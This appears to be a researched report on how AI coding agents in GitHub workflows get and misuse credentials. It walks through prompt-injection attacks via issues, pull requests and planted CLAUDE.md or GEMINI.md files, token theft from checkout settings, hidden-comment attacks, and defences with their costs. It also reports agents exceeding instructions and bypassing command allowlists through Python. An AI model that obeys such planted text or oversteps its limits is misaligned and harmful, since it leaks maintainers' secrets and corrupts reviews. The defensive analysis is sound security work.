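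That list doesn't restrict `gh`, which runs outside the sandbox. It also includes GitHub and some Google services, which accept uploads. Magpie therefore relies on confirmation prompts to control what the agent does with the GitHub login. This is the weak point of the setup, because the login gives the agent its most powerful access and users don't always read the prompts. A maintainer could reduce the danger by giving `gh` a fine-grained token for a few repositories, much as Micah Lee does for his agents, but the agent would then lose some of the access that made the login useful.

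The agent can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Magpie adds a warning banner to the approval prompt and keeps the sandbox's state visible on screen, so a user would have to overlook both to approve the request by mistake.

The agent can still read any secret in the project's own files or in a report. It also gets any MCP servers that the user has set up for other work, along with their tokens, so Magpie recommends checking for unused servers every quarter. Magpie doesn't claim to stop an attacker who already knows that the project contains a secret and writes a report to extract it.

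### Codex's default limits

OpenAI's Codex has stricter default settings and leaves less for the user to configure. On a laptop, the operating system prevents the agent's commands from using the network or writing outside the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. Codex asks the user before doing either. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends read-only access, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo a bad edit.

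Parts of the workspace are also read-only, including `.git`, where Git keeps the project's history, and the `.codex` and `.agents` folders. So Codex can repair the extractor's path check and run the tests, but it should need approval to commit the change and again to push it. A planted instruction also can't get Codex to quietly rewrite the files in `.codex` to weaken the next session's protections.

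Under these defaults, a developer's GitHub login can stay on the laptop while the agent works, but the agent's commands can't use it without permission. Connected apps are a possible gap. Codex always requests approval before an action that the app labels as destructive, so this protection depends on the app labeling its actions correctly.

The closed network removes much of the convenience that made the existing login appealing. Codex can't read the failed Windows test on GitHub until the user approves a request or opens the network. Users can easily allow too much access when they open it, because the setting that turns on network access allows connections to any site. They have to switch on a separate proxy to restrict the agent to chosen domains.

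Users who tire of approval prompts can send them to a second agent, which looks for signs that the first is stealing data, searching for credentials, taking destructive actions or making lasting changes to security settings. If this reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the action doesn't go ahead. Users can also turn off both the sandbox and the prompts. OpenAI warns that if they do this inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

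OpenAI is more cautious about secrets in the cloud version of Codex. Codex can use them while it installs the project's dependencies, but the service removes them before the agent starts. A company that wants its agents to have standing access to private services must therefore provide that access some other way.

### Secrets in saved approvals

Approval prompts can themselves leak credentials. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password in it, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.

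Claude Code configures Git to ignore this file, but only in the developer's personal settings on that computer, which aren't copied with the project. If somebody clones the project on another machine, or has already committed the file, Git can include it in the next push.

Apiiro, a company that sells application security products, searched public GitHub repositories for the file from 1 to 3 November 2026, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Apiiro found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret, and they contained 1,379 different secrets in total.

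Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* gives a larger figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, alongside the count of 104,185 files, as though both came from the same search. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains that the larger figure also includes secrets from older versions of the file, a settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved conversations with agents. Dividing 2,539 by 104,185 would therefore overstate the rate.

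Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, though one organization it notified confirmed that its key did. Most copies of the file presumably never leave the developer's machine, so the 1.1% isn't the chance that a given user will leak a secret. The total also depends on how Apiiro recognises a secret. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of the 1,122 files, because a password typed into a command can look like any other word.

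GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect leaked secrets, counted 31,088 different credentials that users had published in this way between January 2025 and 7 November 2026. About 17% of them (5,343) were valid when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly count of published credentials fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know what caused the fall, though a supporter of persistent credentials could take it as a sign that the problem is a fixable fault in one product.

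In every one of the roughly 3,000 cases that GitGuardian examined, the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the approval prompt writes. This suggests that Claude Code wrote the rules, although Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created and committed the exposed files by hand, because Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. Agents may also have helped publish the files. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the settings file.

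The leaks also occur outside GitHub, in public package registries. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes an earlier scan of roughly 46,500 packages by Lakera, another security company. Lakera found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of the files contained live credentials. So a developer who publishes a package can expose a secret even if the repository is private.

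These studies are better evidence against pasting long-lived secrets into an agent's session than against staying logged in to GitHub. Only 42 of the 1,379 secrets in Apiiro's study were tokens for GitHub, GitLab or the package registry npm, while 379 were database passwords. A developer who has logged in with `gh` doesn't need to type the token into a command, so saving the command doesn't expose it.

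Organizations can also block the file itself. GitLab suggests a push rule that rejects any attempt to add it to any branch. The rule doesn't check changes to copies already in the repository, so organizations have to remove those first.

### Credentials in configuration files

Agents also get persistent credentials from the files that specify how they connect to outside tools. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports on a study of about 82,000 such files by Hush Security, which sells security products. Each file can have several slots for credentials. A careful developer fills a slot with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere, but Hush found what appeared to be the credential itself in 12% of the slots.

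Hush looked for known token formats and random-looking text. It calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search excludes forks, covers only the default branch of each repository, and limits the number of results. The figures may still overstate the present danger, since Hush did not try to log in with anything it found, and some owners will have revoked their credentials.

The study's findings on the credentials' reach and duration are more useful. Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organization, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials whose type had a known expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default. The expiry figure partly supports the case for persistent credentials, because a project that insists on short-lived ones will have to work against the default settings of many of the services it uses. It also means that a credential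 leaked in one careless commit can remain dangerous for years.

A secret deleted from a file can remain exposed in the file's history, so the owner has to revoke the credential with the service that issued it. Hush examined up to seven earlier versions of 7,681 files that contained credentials and found 243 files from which somebody had removed a secret that was still in the history.

### The ARTEX intrusion

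Attackers now use agents to search for these mistakes. ARTEX, which a GitHub user published in July 2026, is an open-source framework for testing an organization's defences. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. On 5 November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reported that attackers were using ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in to organizations' systems.

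Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, which presents GitGuardian's view of the case, describes an intrusion in which an agent found an application's secret in public code and used it to sign in as that application. Five minutes after starting its search, the agent began taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft cloud service that stores passwords and keys. Some of its first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. The agent corrected them about 28 seconds later, without human help.

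The intrusion shows how quickly one leaked credential can lead to others. It is not evidence that repair agents leak credentials, because the agent in this case belonged to the attackers. Like a bot's standing token or an app's private key, the stolen secret identified a program and worked without a person present.

Five minutes is also well within the life of a one-hour token, so expiry would not necessarily have prevented this intrusion. But many leaked secrets keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. In another test, it gave an ARTEX agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including a key that had apparently been deleted one commit after it was added.

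Supporters of persistent credentials can reply that organizations should monitor how their logins are used. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ARTEX does not hide its rapid bursts of requests by default, so they stand out in logs. But a login with a valid secret looks normal at first, and five minutes leaves little time to react. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns that future tools may be stealthier.

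A stolen persistent credential remains usable until its owner revokes it, and even large companies can be slow to do so. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft's CI workflows to publish malicious packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of the company's repositories. A project that relies on an app installation could likewise fail to replace the app's private key after it is stolen.

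## Whether the access can be turned against the repository

An outsider who opens an issue on `archive-tools` can't push code, label the issue or read the project's CI secrets. The agent that reads the issue may be able to do some or all of this. If the outsider's text leads the agent to act, GitHub can check whether the agent's token permits the action, but not whether the outsider prompted it.

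This confused deputy problem, which a credential proxy doesn't solve, arises wherever an agent has more rights than the people whose text it reads. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains why issues and pull requests are well suited to exploiting it. Maintainers write a project's README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users. But anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it, often with a token that can change the repository.

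### Attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* tests attacks on AI agents in real CI workflows. For each run, the researchers created a temporary public repository, installed a workflow containing an agent, and submitted an attack as an outsider would. GitHub ran the job on its own machines. Where possible, the researchers checked the result through GitHub's API, for example by looking for a token in a comment. They tried eleven attacks on agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline), running each combination of attack, workflow and model five times.

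The researchers used the providers' own published example workflows, changing only the trigger in Google's. The original trigger withholds the repository's secrets from pull requests that come from forks. The replacement, which Google documents with a security warning, supplies them, so the results on stealing the project's Gemini API key apply only to projects that have made the same change. No maintainer approved any run in advance. A maintainer can prevent the attack by refusing to approve a run, but approving it leaves the agent just as exposed.

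Running the attacks live matters because simulations often get the outcome wrong. The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, task and model live and compared the results with the predictions of three simulators. Fourteen of the 69 attacks succeeded live. One simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten of these successes and the other two missed all of them, because a simulated shell doesn't contain the credentials found on a real machine. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight combinations that failed live.

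GitHub's own rules can also determine whether an attack works. In one attack, instructions in a failing test's error message reached an agent that repairs broken builds. When the researchers ran it from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs. The job never started when they ran the attack from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow requires. The researchers dropped the attack from their results.

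### The token left behind by the checkout step

Most CI jobs begin with a standard step, `actions/checkout`, that copies the repository onto the machine. By default, it also saves the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` in the copy's git settings so later git commands can log in. The step encodes the token, but anyone can decode it.

The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex workflow removes this token from the environment variables that the agent's commands receive, and blocks connections to outside servers. Three simpler attacks failed against limits of this kind. But the sandbox lets the agent read files in the workspace, including the git settings. Instructions in a pull request's description told the agent to read those settings and include what it found in its review, which the workflow then posted as a public comment.

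This attack worked on GPT-4o mini in all five runs and never on GPT-5 or GPT-5.4. The designer of such a workflow could easily believe the agent had no credential, because nobody deliberately gave it one. OpenAI's sample workflow for security reviews avoids the mistake by leaving no GitHub credential in the copy.

The researchers counted the theft as a success once the token appeared in the comment. A real attacker would also have to use the token before the job ended, when `GITHUB_TOKEN` stops working. The attacker may have little time to do so if the agent posts its review at the end of the job.

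### Instructions in a configuration file

Newer models mostly ignored instructions in a pull request's description, but many obeyed equivalent instructions in a configuration file that the same pull request added.

Coding agents look for a file in which maintainers explain the project's conventions, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, Codex reads `AGENTS.md` and Google's Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. The harness loads this file before the agent starts its task and treats it as instructions from the people in charge. An outsider can add such a file to a pull request. The checkout step copies the project as it would look after the merge, so the harness loads the outsider's file as instructions for reviewing that pull request, even though nobody has accepted it yet.

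A model has some chance of resisting instructions in a stranger's text when the harness presents the text as material to review. Once the harness has loaded the text as project policy, the model can't distinguish it from a file that the maintainers wrote. One test used an instruction to find the Gemini API key in the process that had started the agent's command. The instruction failed in every run with all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but succeeded in every run when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

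GitHub usually guards against hostile pull requests by withholding privileges from code that arrives from a fork. This doesn't solve the problem here, because the outsider uses text to direct an agent that already has privileges.

Another attack used a pull request and needed no credential. The pull request added code to protect a website's forms, but the code compared secret tokens in a way that leaks information through timing. It also added a `CLAUDE.md` file with a note that a separate team reviews such comparisons. Claude wrote in its review that the project handled the comparisons appropriately. When the researchers left out the file, Claude reported the flaw. An attacker could try the same against the archive extractor by submitting a weak path check with a note that path handling is outside the reviewer's scope.

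The table counts the attacks that worked on each model. It leaves out one attack that only runs up costs.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
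| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both configuration-file attacks. They were the newest models tested from their companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, resisted neither, so a maintainer can't assume that upgrading the model will prevent these attacks.

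The attack that runs up costs worked on all four providers' agents, including one running Claude Opus 4.7. Each very long pull request kept the agent busy and cost the project $1.11. In another attack, an issue made Cline's agent publish a list of the owner's private repositories. Cline's example lets anyone start the agent by mentioning it in a comment.

The results don't seem to depend on exact wording. The researchers had a model rephrase two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways each. Every version in a configuration file worked, and every version in a pull request's description failed. Configuration-file attacks on Claude Code also succeeded in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Stealing a token through the pull request's description also worked every time on Hugging Face, perhaps because the agent there doesn't separate such text from its configuration.

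The samples are small. An attack that failed in all five runs could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, and one that succeeded in all five could have a rate as low as 57%. Each model also faced only two configuration-file attacks. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing, so some of the results may be out of date.

### Defences and what they cost

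The same researchers tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Reviews completed | Attacks that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| Not keeping the checkout token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Four misled reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up costs |
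| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four misled reviews, running up costs |
| Removing Markdown files from the checkout | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Token theft and a misled review through the description, running up costs |
| Reviewing only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All |
| First three defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | A misled review through the description, running up costs |
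| First three defences plus the author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None |

Every project should adopt the first defence, a one-line setting (`persist-credentials: false`) that had no drawbacks in this test. It removes only the token that the checkout step saves, so it didn't protect the Gemini key, which was in a running program.

The author filter got a perfect score because all nine attacks came from outsiders, whose submissions it refuses to review. It would not protect against a bad configuration file that the project had already merged. Like strict integrity filtering, it also shuts out helpful outsiders, such as the stranger who reported the extractor flaw.

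Preventing the agent from merging stopped none of the nine, because none of them required a merge. The limit is still worthwhile because it keeps a misled reviewer from merging the bad code by itself. But the review is still wrong, and a maintainer who trusts it may merge the code.

Removing Markdown files also removes legitimate documentation from the review, and it covers only one kind of configuration. Gemini CLI can load commands from another file format, and Anthropic's GitHub action supports custom tools in two programming languages. The researchers didn't test these, but an attacker could try them. A sounder fix would have the harness read its configuration only from the main branch, where a maintainer has already accepted it.

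There were only five ordinary tasks, so a drop from 5 to 4 is a single failure. With tools restricted, the task that failed was a review that needed a shell. The table is good evidence of which defence blocks which mechanism, but with so few tasks it is weak evidence of how much useful work each defence would prevent in a real project.

### Hidden instructions on GitHub

To find out whether people attempt such attacks outside experiments, Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. Their data included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, plus a partial archive that starts in August 2025.

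Nakibly and Babo extracted the HTML comments, and two AI models picked out passages that seemed to address an agent. Software discarded text that came from a project's own issue and pull request templates. Nakibly and Babo then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and kept 2,281. Most of these were projects' notes to their own agents, including a few that record approvals. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million of all the items searched.

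More than half of the attacks (24) were aimed at a particular agent that the maintainers run. Seventeen of these targeted an agent that triages issues. The attackers' goals were:

| Goal | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Steal secrets, such as tokens | 19 |
| Use the agent for some other job | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 |

In nine of the attacks, the attacker had prepared carefully enough to name the agent's real tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's workflow files. One issue on Google's Gemini CLI repository looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Hidden text in it instructed the agent that finds duplicate issues to encode the workflow's token and store it under a name that looked like normal output. If a later step had printed the value, the token would have leaked, because GitHub's masking of secrets in logs would not have caught the encoded version.

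Another attack came through a small game bot that turned its users' requests into GitHub issues, which a coding agent then implemented. One user asked for a new command, with hidden instructions to give that user a million points whenever anyone ran it and to conceal this during review. The attack required no stolen secret or technical trick, because the agent only had to treat the request as a specification.

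The count of 43 overstates the number of attackers. One account posted eleven of the 43 in its own repositories to lure agents into starring its other projects. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, so some of those may have been tests.

The count is too low in another respect, because the search excluded visible text, code and agents' configuration files. It therefore doesn't show how often anyone tries the route that worked best in *GitInject*. Hidden instructions also remain dangerous after someone posts them. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, including some in issues that maintainers had closed.

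Nakibly and Babo then tested whether the attacks would work. They gave each of the 43 items to five models acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with imitation tools that recorded requests without carrying them out:

| Model | Obeyed the attack | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 of 43 |
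| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 of 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed the hidden instructions in four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Projects tend to choose small models for agents that run on every new issue, so its results may matter more than those of the other four. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer, it blocked the attack but also left the issue untriaged. In six cases, it gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

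Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in this test, but it would also remove the notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, similar to how GitHub's integrity filter works.

The replay gives only a rough idea of the danger. Each model responded only once, so the researchers could judge only the first step of a multi-step attack. The prompts approximated the targeted projects' real ones. *GitInject* also showed that imitation tools can miss attacks that depend on what is on a real machine. The 43 attacks had mostly been written for older models, and a determined attacker could try many versions.

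### Disclosures about vendors' own workflows

Companies that sell coding agents have made the same mistakes as their customers. In December 2025 Aikido Security published PromptPwnd, a set of cases in which text in issues, pull requests or commits reached agents that could run commands or edit the repository. PromptPwnd showed that outsiders could use these agents to leak secrets or make unauthorized changes. In April 2026 a researcher published Comment and Control, an attack that extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents running in CI jobs, using only pull request titles and issue comments.

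*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* describes a related attack on Cline, in which instructions in an issue reached the company's triage agent. The attack then planted files in a cache that a release workflow also used, which made it possible to publish a package without authorization. The triage agent didn't need permission to publish, because the release workflow had it. Limiting the agent's token would not have been enough while the two workflows shared a cache.

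The same study found a flaw in Google's published example of a workflow that triages issues on a schedule. Google's action had no default check on who could trigger it. Google fixed the example after the researchers reported the flaw. According to the study, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions adopted better safeguards, such as checks on who may start the agent.

A project can switch these checks off, and has a reason to if it runs a triage agent. OpenAI's own workflow for labelling issues on the Codex repository let any user start the agent, since strangers file many of the issues, and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report about this workflow. Two of the 43 attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census targeted this agent, and GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instructions in both during the replay.

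### Scripts that trust an agent's output

The workflow study, published in May 2026, also measured how common such flaws are. The researchers built a program that traces how text from an outsider can travel through a workflow, and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. The program reported 519 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers reviewed them by hand and judged 496 exploitable (about 3.7% of the workflows), of which 343 were previously unknown.

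In 103 of the 496 cases, the outsider's text reached an agent that could act directly, for example by running commands. In 419 cases (84.5%), the text influenced the model's output, which a later script used. Some cases involved both. OpenAI's issue labeller also has the second flaw. Its agent suggests labels, and a separate job with permission to edit issues applies them.

This finding matters for designs in which the agent has no credential, because separating the agent from the job that writes to GitHub doesn't help if that job follows any instruction in the agent's output. Staged writes and fixed verdicts guard against this. But a script that inserts the agent's text into a shell command could let the attacker run anything the job can run.

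The 496 cases differ a lot in severity. In 391, an attacker could affect something on GitHub, though the effect might be only a wrong label. In 307, an attacker could influence a shell command or another tool. About four in five cases used `ai-inference`, an action that sends a prompt to a model and returns its answer, so many of the cases involve a simpler setup than an agent choosing its own tools.

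The researchers also worked from the workflow files and didn't attack the projects. In 24 of the 26 responses received by publication, maintainers had accepted or fixed the reported problem, which suggests that most of the reports were sound. But maintainers who disagreed may have been less likely to reply.

### Settings in coding harnesses

A harness can restrict an agent even when the agent's credential doesn't. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such restrictions work in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 23 programming tasks and planted misleading material in each one, often disguised as a normal part of the job. In one task, maintenance notes claimed that the agent had to delete a queue before it could repair a scheduler.

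They ran every harness with the same model, GLM-5.2, ten times for each task and setting, for 2,500 trials in total. Separate checks recorded how much of the real task the agent completed and how many of the attacker's goals it carried out. The table gives the share of checks passed with each setting off and then on, for harnesses where both were possible:

| Setting | Attacker's goals | Real task |
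|---|---|---|
| Approving actions automatically | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Blocking network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Allowing only listed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Blocking listed commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Restricting connected tools (MCP) | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Restricting file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
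| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filtering for prompt injection (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval had the largest effect. It helped the agent finish its work, but it also let almost every attack through. A second AI model reviewed requests when this setting was off, so the result doesn't show how well a human reviewer would have done.

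Filtering for prompt injection barely helped, probably because the attacks looked like ordinary instructions for the job. Blocking network access was much more effective, but it also stopped agents from downloading software they needed for the real task. Marking a project as untrusted reduced task completion only for Gemini CLI, which would not start. The other four harnesses completed their tasks, and fewer attacks on them succeeded, so this setting may protect against hostile configuration files with little effect on normal work.

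Agents could get around a list of permitted commands, and a repair agent often could too. In one trial, the harness blocked a malicious checking program that was not on the list. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. An agent that repairs the extractor needs Python to run the tests, so its owner can't simply take Python off the list.

These percentages come from one model and from tasks designed to contain attacks, so they don't predict how often a real repository would be attacked. The comparison between settings is more useful, and it supports Apache Magpie's approach of relying mainly on network limits and treating lists of commands as an extra precaution.

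### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken actions outside their assigned scope in simulations. Zhu and colleagues also cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that network isolation failed during cybersecurity evaluations.

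Security work makes such behaviour more likely to cause harm, because the agent has permission to attack something. A hunter agent allowed to attack a copy of the extractor in its sandbox could also test the project's live website, if the site is reachable from there. The Cloudflare agents that edited source code to make their exploits work harmed nobody, because they did it in a sandbox.

Defences against hostile text, such as integrity filtering, removing HTML comments and reviewing only trusted authors' work, don't help here because nobody has written any. Clear instructions should help, as they did in the experiment that Rashidi cites. But OpenAI's model violated its instructions, so a designer also needs limits that the agent can't override.

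### What each credential design would have limited

A credential's design affects some of these harms much more than others:

| Harm | No credential | Short-lived or proxied credential | Persistent credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent publishes a GitHub token | It has none, provided that the checkout step leaves none | A short-lived token soon expires, and a proxied one never reaches the agent | A published token works until it expires or its owner revokes it |
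| The agent reveals private repositories | It can see only what is in its bundle | It can see only those that the token covers | It can see everything the login covers |
| The agent moves a release tag | It can't | It can if the token has Contents (write) and no proxy or rule stops it | It can, perhaps in many repositories |
| The agent posts something against instructions | It can't, unless a later job posts its output | It can if the token allows comments | It can, perhaps in many repositories |
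| A later script obeys a forged verdict | The script's checks decide | The script's checks decide | The script's checks decide |
| The agent overlooks or writes malicious code | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Of the 43 attacks in the census, 19 sought secrets, and withholding credentials would be most effective against these. But the project would have to keep every secret out of the agent's reach, including the key for the language model as well as the GitHub token.

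A narrow token would be enough to stop some of the other attacks. The eleven bait issues asked agents to star and follow things across GitHub, which requires a login that acts as a user, such as a developer's own. An installation token for one repository shouldn't be able to do that.

Network access matters more than the GitHub credential in determining whether an agent can attack systems outside its scope. An agent with no token can still probe a live website if its sandbox allows the connection. Pre-arranged context in its pure form prevents this because the agent has no network access. A repair agent with a short-lived token can have nearly the same protection if a proxy lets it reach only GitHub.

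No choice of credential would have prevented the eight attempts to forge a verdict, the million-point backdoor or the misled code reviews, because each attacker wanted the agent to produce its normal kind of output with the wrong content.

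## What restricted access costs in reliability

Restrictions that block attacks can also block useful work. The strictest set of defences in *GitInject* stopped every attack but left two of five ordinary reviews unfinished. An agent that can't fetch what it needs may similarly find fewer flaws or write worse patches.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of how the three credential designs affect reliability. A good one would keep the model, the harness and the flaws to find and fix the same, and change only the credential. The harness has to stay the same because results can shift from one release to the next. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bugs with a single model. Later releases processed nearly twice as much text without fixing significantly more bugs. Changes to the harness's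 security components generally did no harm, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to tighten them.

Existing studies vary factors other than the agent's credentials, such as what it knows at the start or whether it can run code. An agent can have a complete copy of the code and a working build without any credential, so these studies are more useful for preparing a sandbox than for choosing an access token.

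### How each design fails on the archive extractor

A pre-arranged context bundle fails when it lacks something the agent needs. Suppose the extractor calls a path-checking helper that lives in a second repository, and the bundle contains the call but not the helper. The agent can't tell whether the helper already removes `..` from file names. A cautious agent asks for the missing file and waits, while an overconfident one adds its own check, which may duplicate or contradict the helper.

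A missing library is worse for triage. If the project won't build, the agent can't run the hostile zip file, and it may answer "not reproduced" about a flaw it never tested. A maintainer could then close a valid report. The script that accepts the agent's verdict should offer "could not run" as a separate answer.

The bundle can also go out of date. Suppose the agent fixes the path check in Monday's version of the code while a maintainer merges a change that decodes percent-encoded file names after the check runs. The two changes touch different lines, so Git combines them without a conflict. But an entry named `%2e%2e/outside.txt` now passes the check and is then decoded to `../outside.txt`. The agent's regression test still passes because it uses the plain `..` form. Rerunning the tests on the latest code, though sensible, would miss this problem, so the agent or a reviewer has to look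 at what changed since Monday.

A short-lived credential can expire before the work is finished. If the agent receives a one-hour token at 2:00 and tries to push its fix at 3:10, GitHub rejects the push. If the harness then deletes the sandbox, the patch is lost. This is much more likely with some agents than with others. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs in interactive software, gave each agent up to eight hours per task. Grok 4.6 averaged 12 minutes and Qwen 3.8 Flash averaged 102 minutes, although they passed nearly the same share of tasks (59.0% and 57.5%). A one-hour token would usually last until Grok finished but expire while Qwen was still working.

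The designer can avoid most token expiries by requesting the write token only when the patch is ready, or by having a trusted service renew it. Delays in human review are harder to handle. If a reviewer comments on the patch three days later, the service has to start a new run with a new token, and that run has only the context the first run saved.

Narrow scope causes a failure that is harder to notice. When a token doesn't cover a private repository, GitHub returns a "not found" error. An agent looking for other copies of the faulty helper might conclude that none exist.

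Renewing credentials by hand is a small burden for someone at a keyboard. *Scope credentials to the container; re-paste PATs on every rebuild* (2026), a developer's record of a design decision, describes a setup in which the user pastes in their personal access token again after every rebuild of the agent's container. The developer expects this to take a few seconds and accepts it because the setup keeps one compromised session away from other repositories. But if the container is rebuilt during an overnight scan, the scan could have to wait until morning for someone to paste in the token.

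An agent with a persistent credential avoids these interruptions. It can read the failed Windows test, correct how the code handles backslashes, push again and return when the reviewer comments. It can also repeat a mistake in more places. Suppose it finds the extractor's helper in three other repositories and adds to all four the faulty check that lets files into `/srv/app/uploads-old`. Each project's tests pass, and four teams believe they have fixed the flaw. A token limited to `archive-tools` would have confined the bad patch to one project, but would also have left the other three copies unrepaired.

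Running several agents at once adds another risk. *The OpenHands Vulnerability Fixer* (Neubig, 2026) describes an application that assigns each vulnerability to a separate agent and opens pull requests with the fixes. If two vulnerabilities involve the same helper code, the agents could change it in incompatible ways. Neubig gives no success rates for the application.

Nobody seems to have counted how often tokens expire during a repair or bundles go stale. These failures follow from how the systems work, but it is uncertain how much they matter in practice.

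### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best large-scale evidence that fixed inputs can suffice comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven teams' systems searched for flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software. The organizers sent each system either a whole repository or a repository with a recent change to examine. The system could return an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a verdict on another tool's warning, or a report that linked these together. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

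DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

| Measure | All seven systems together |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for unplanted flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per competition task | About $152 |

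The totals count a flaw if any team found it, so no single system did this well. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of any successful submission, including a triggering input or a verdict on a warning, so it isn't the cost of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overstates the cost of a patch because it includes seven teams' overlapping work and all their other submissions.

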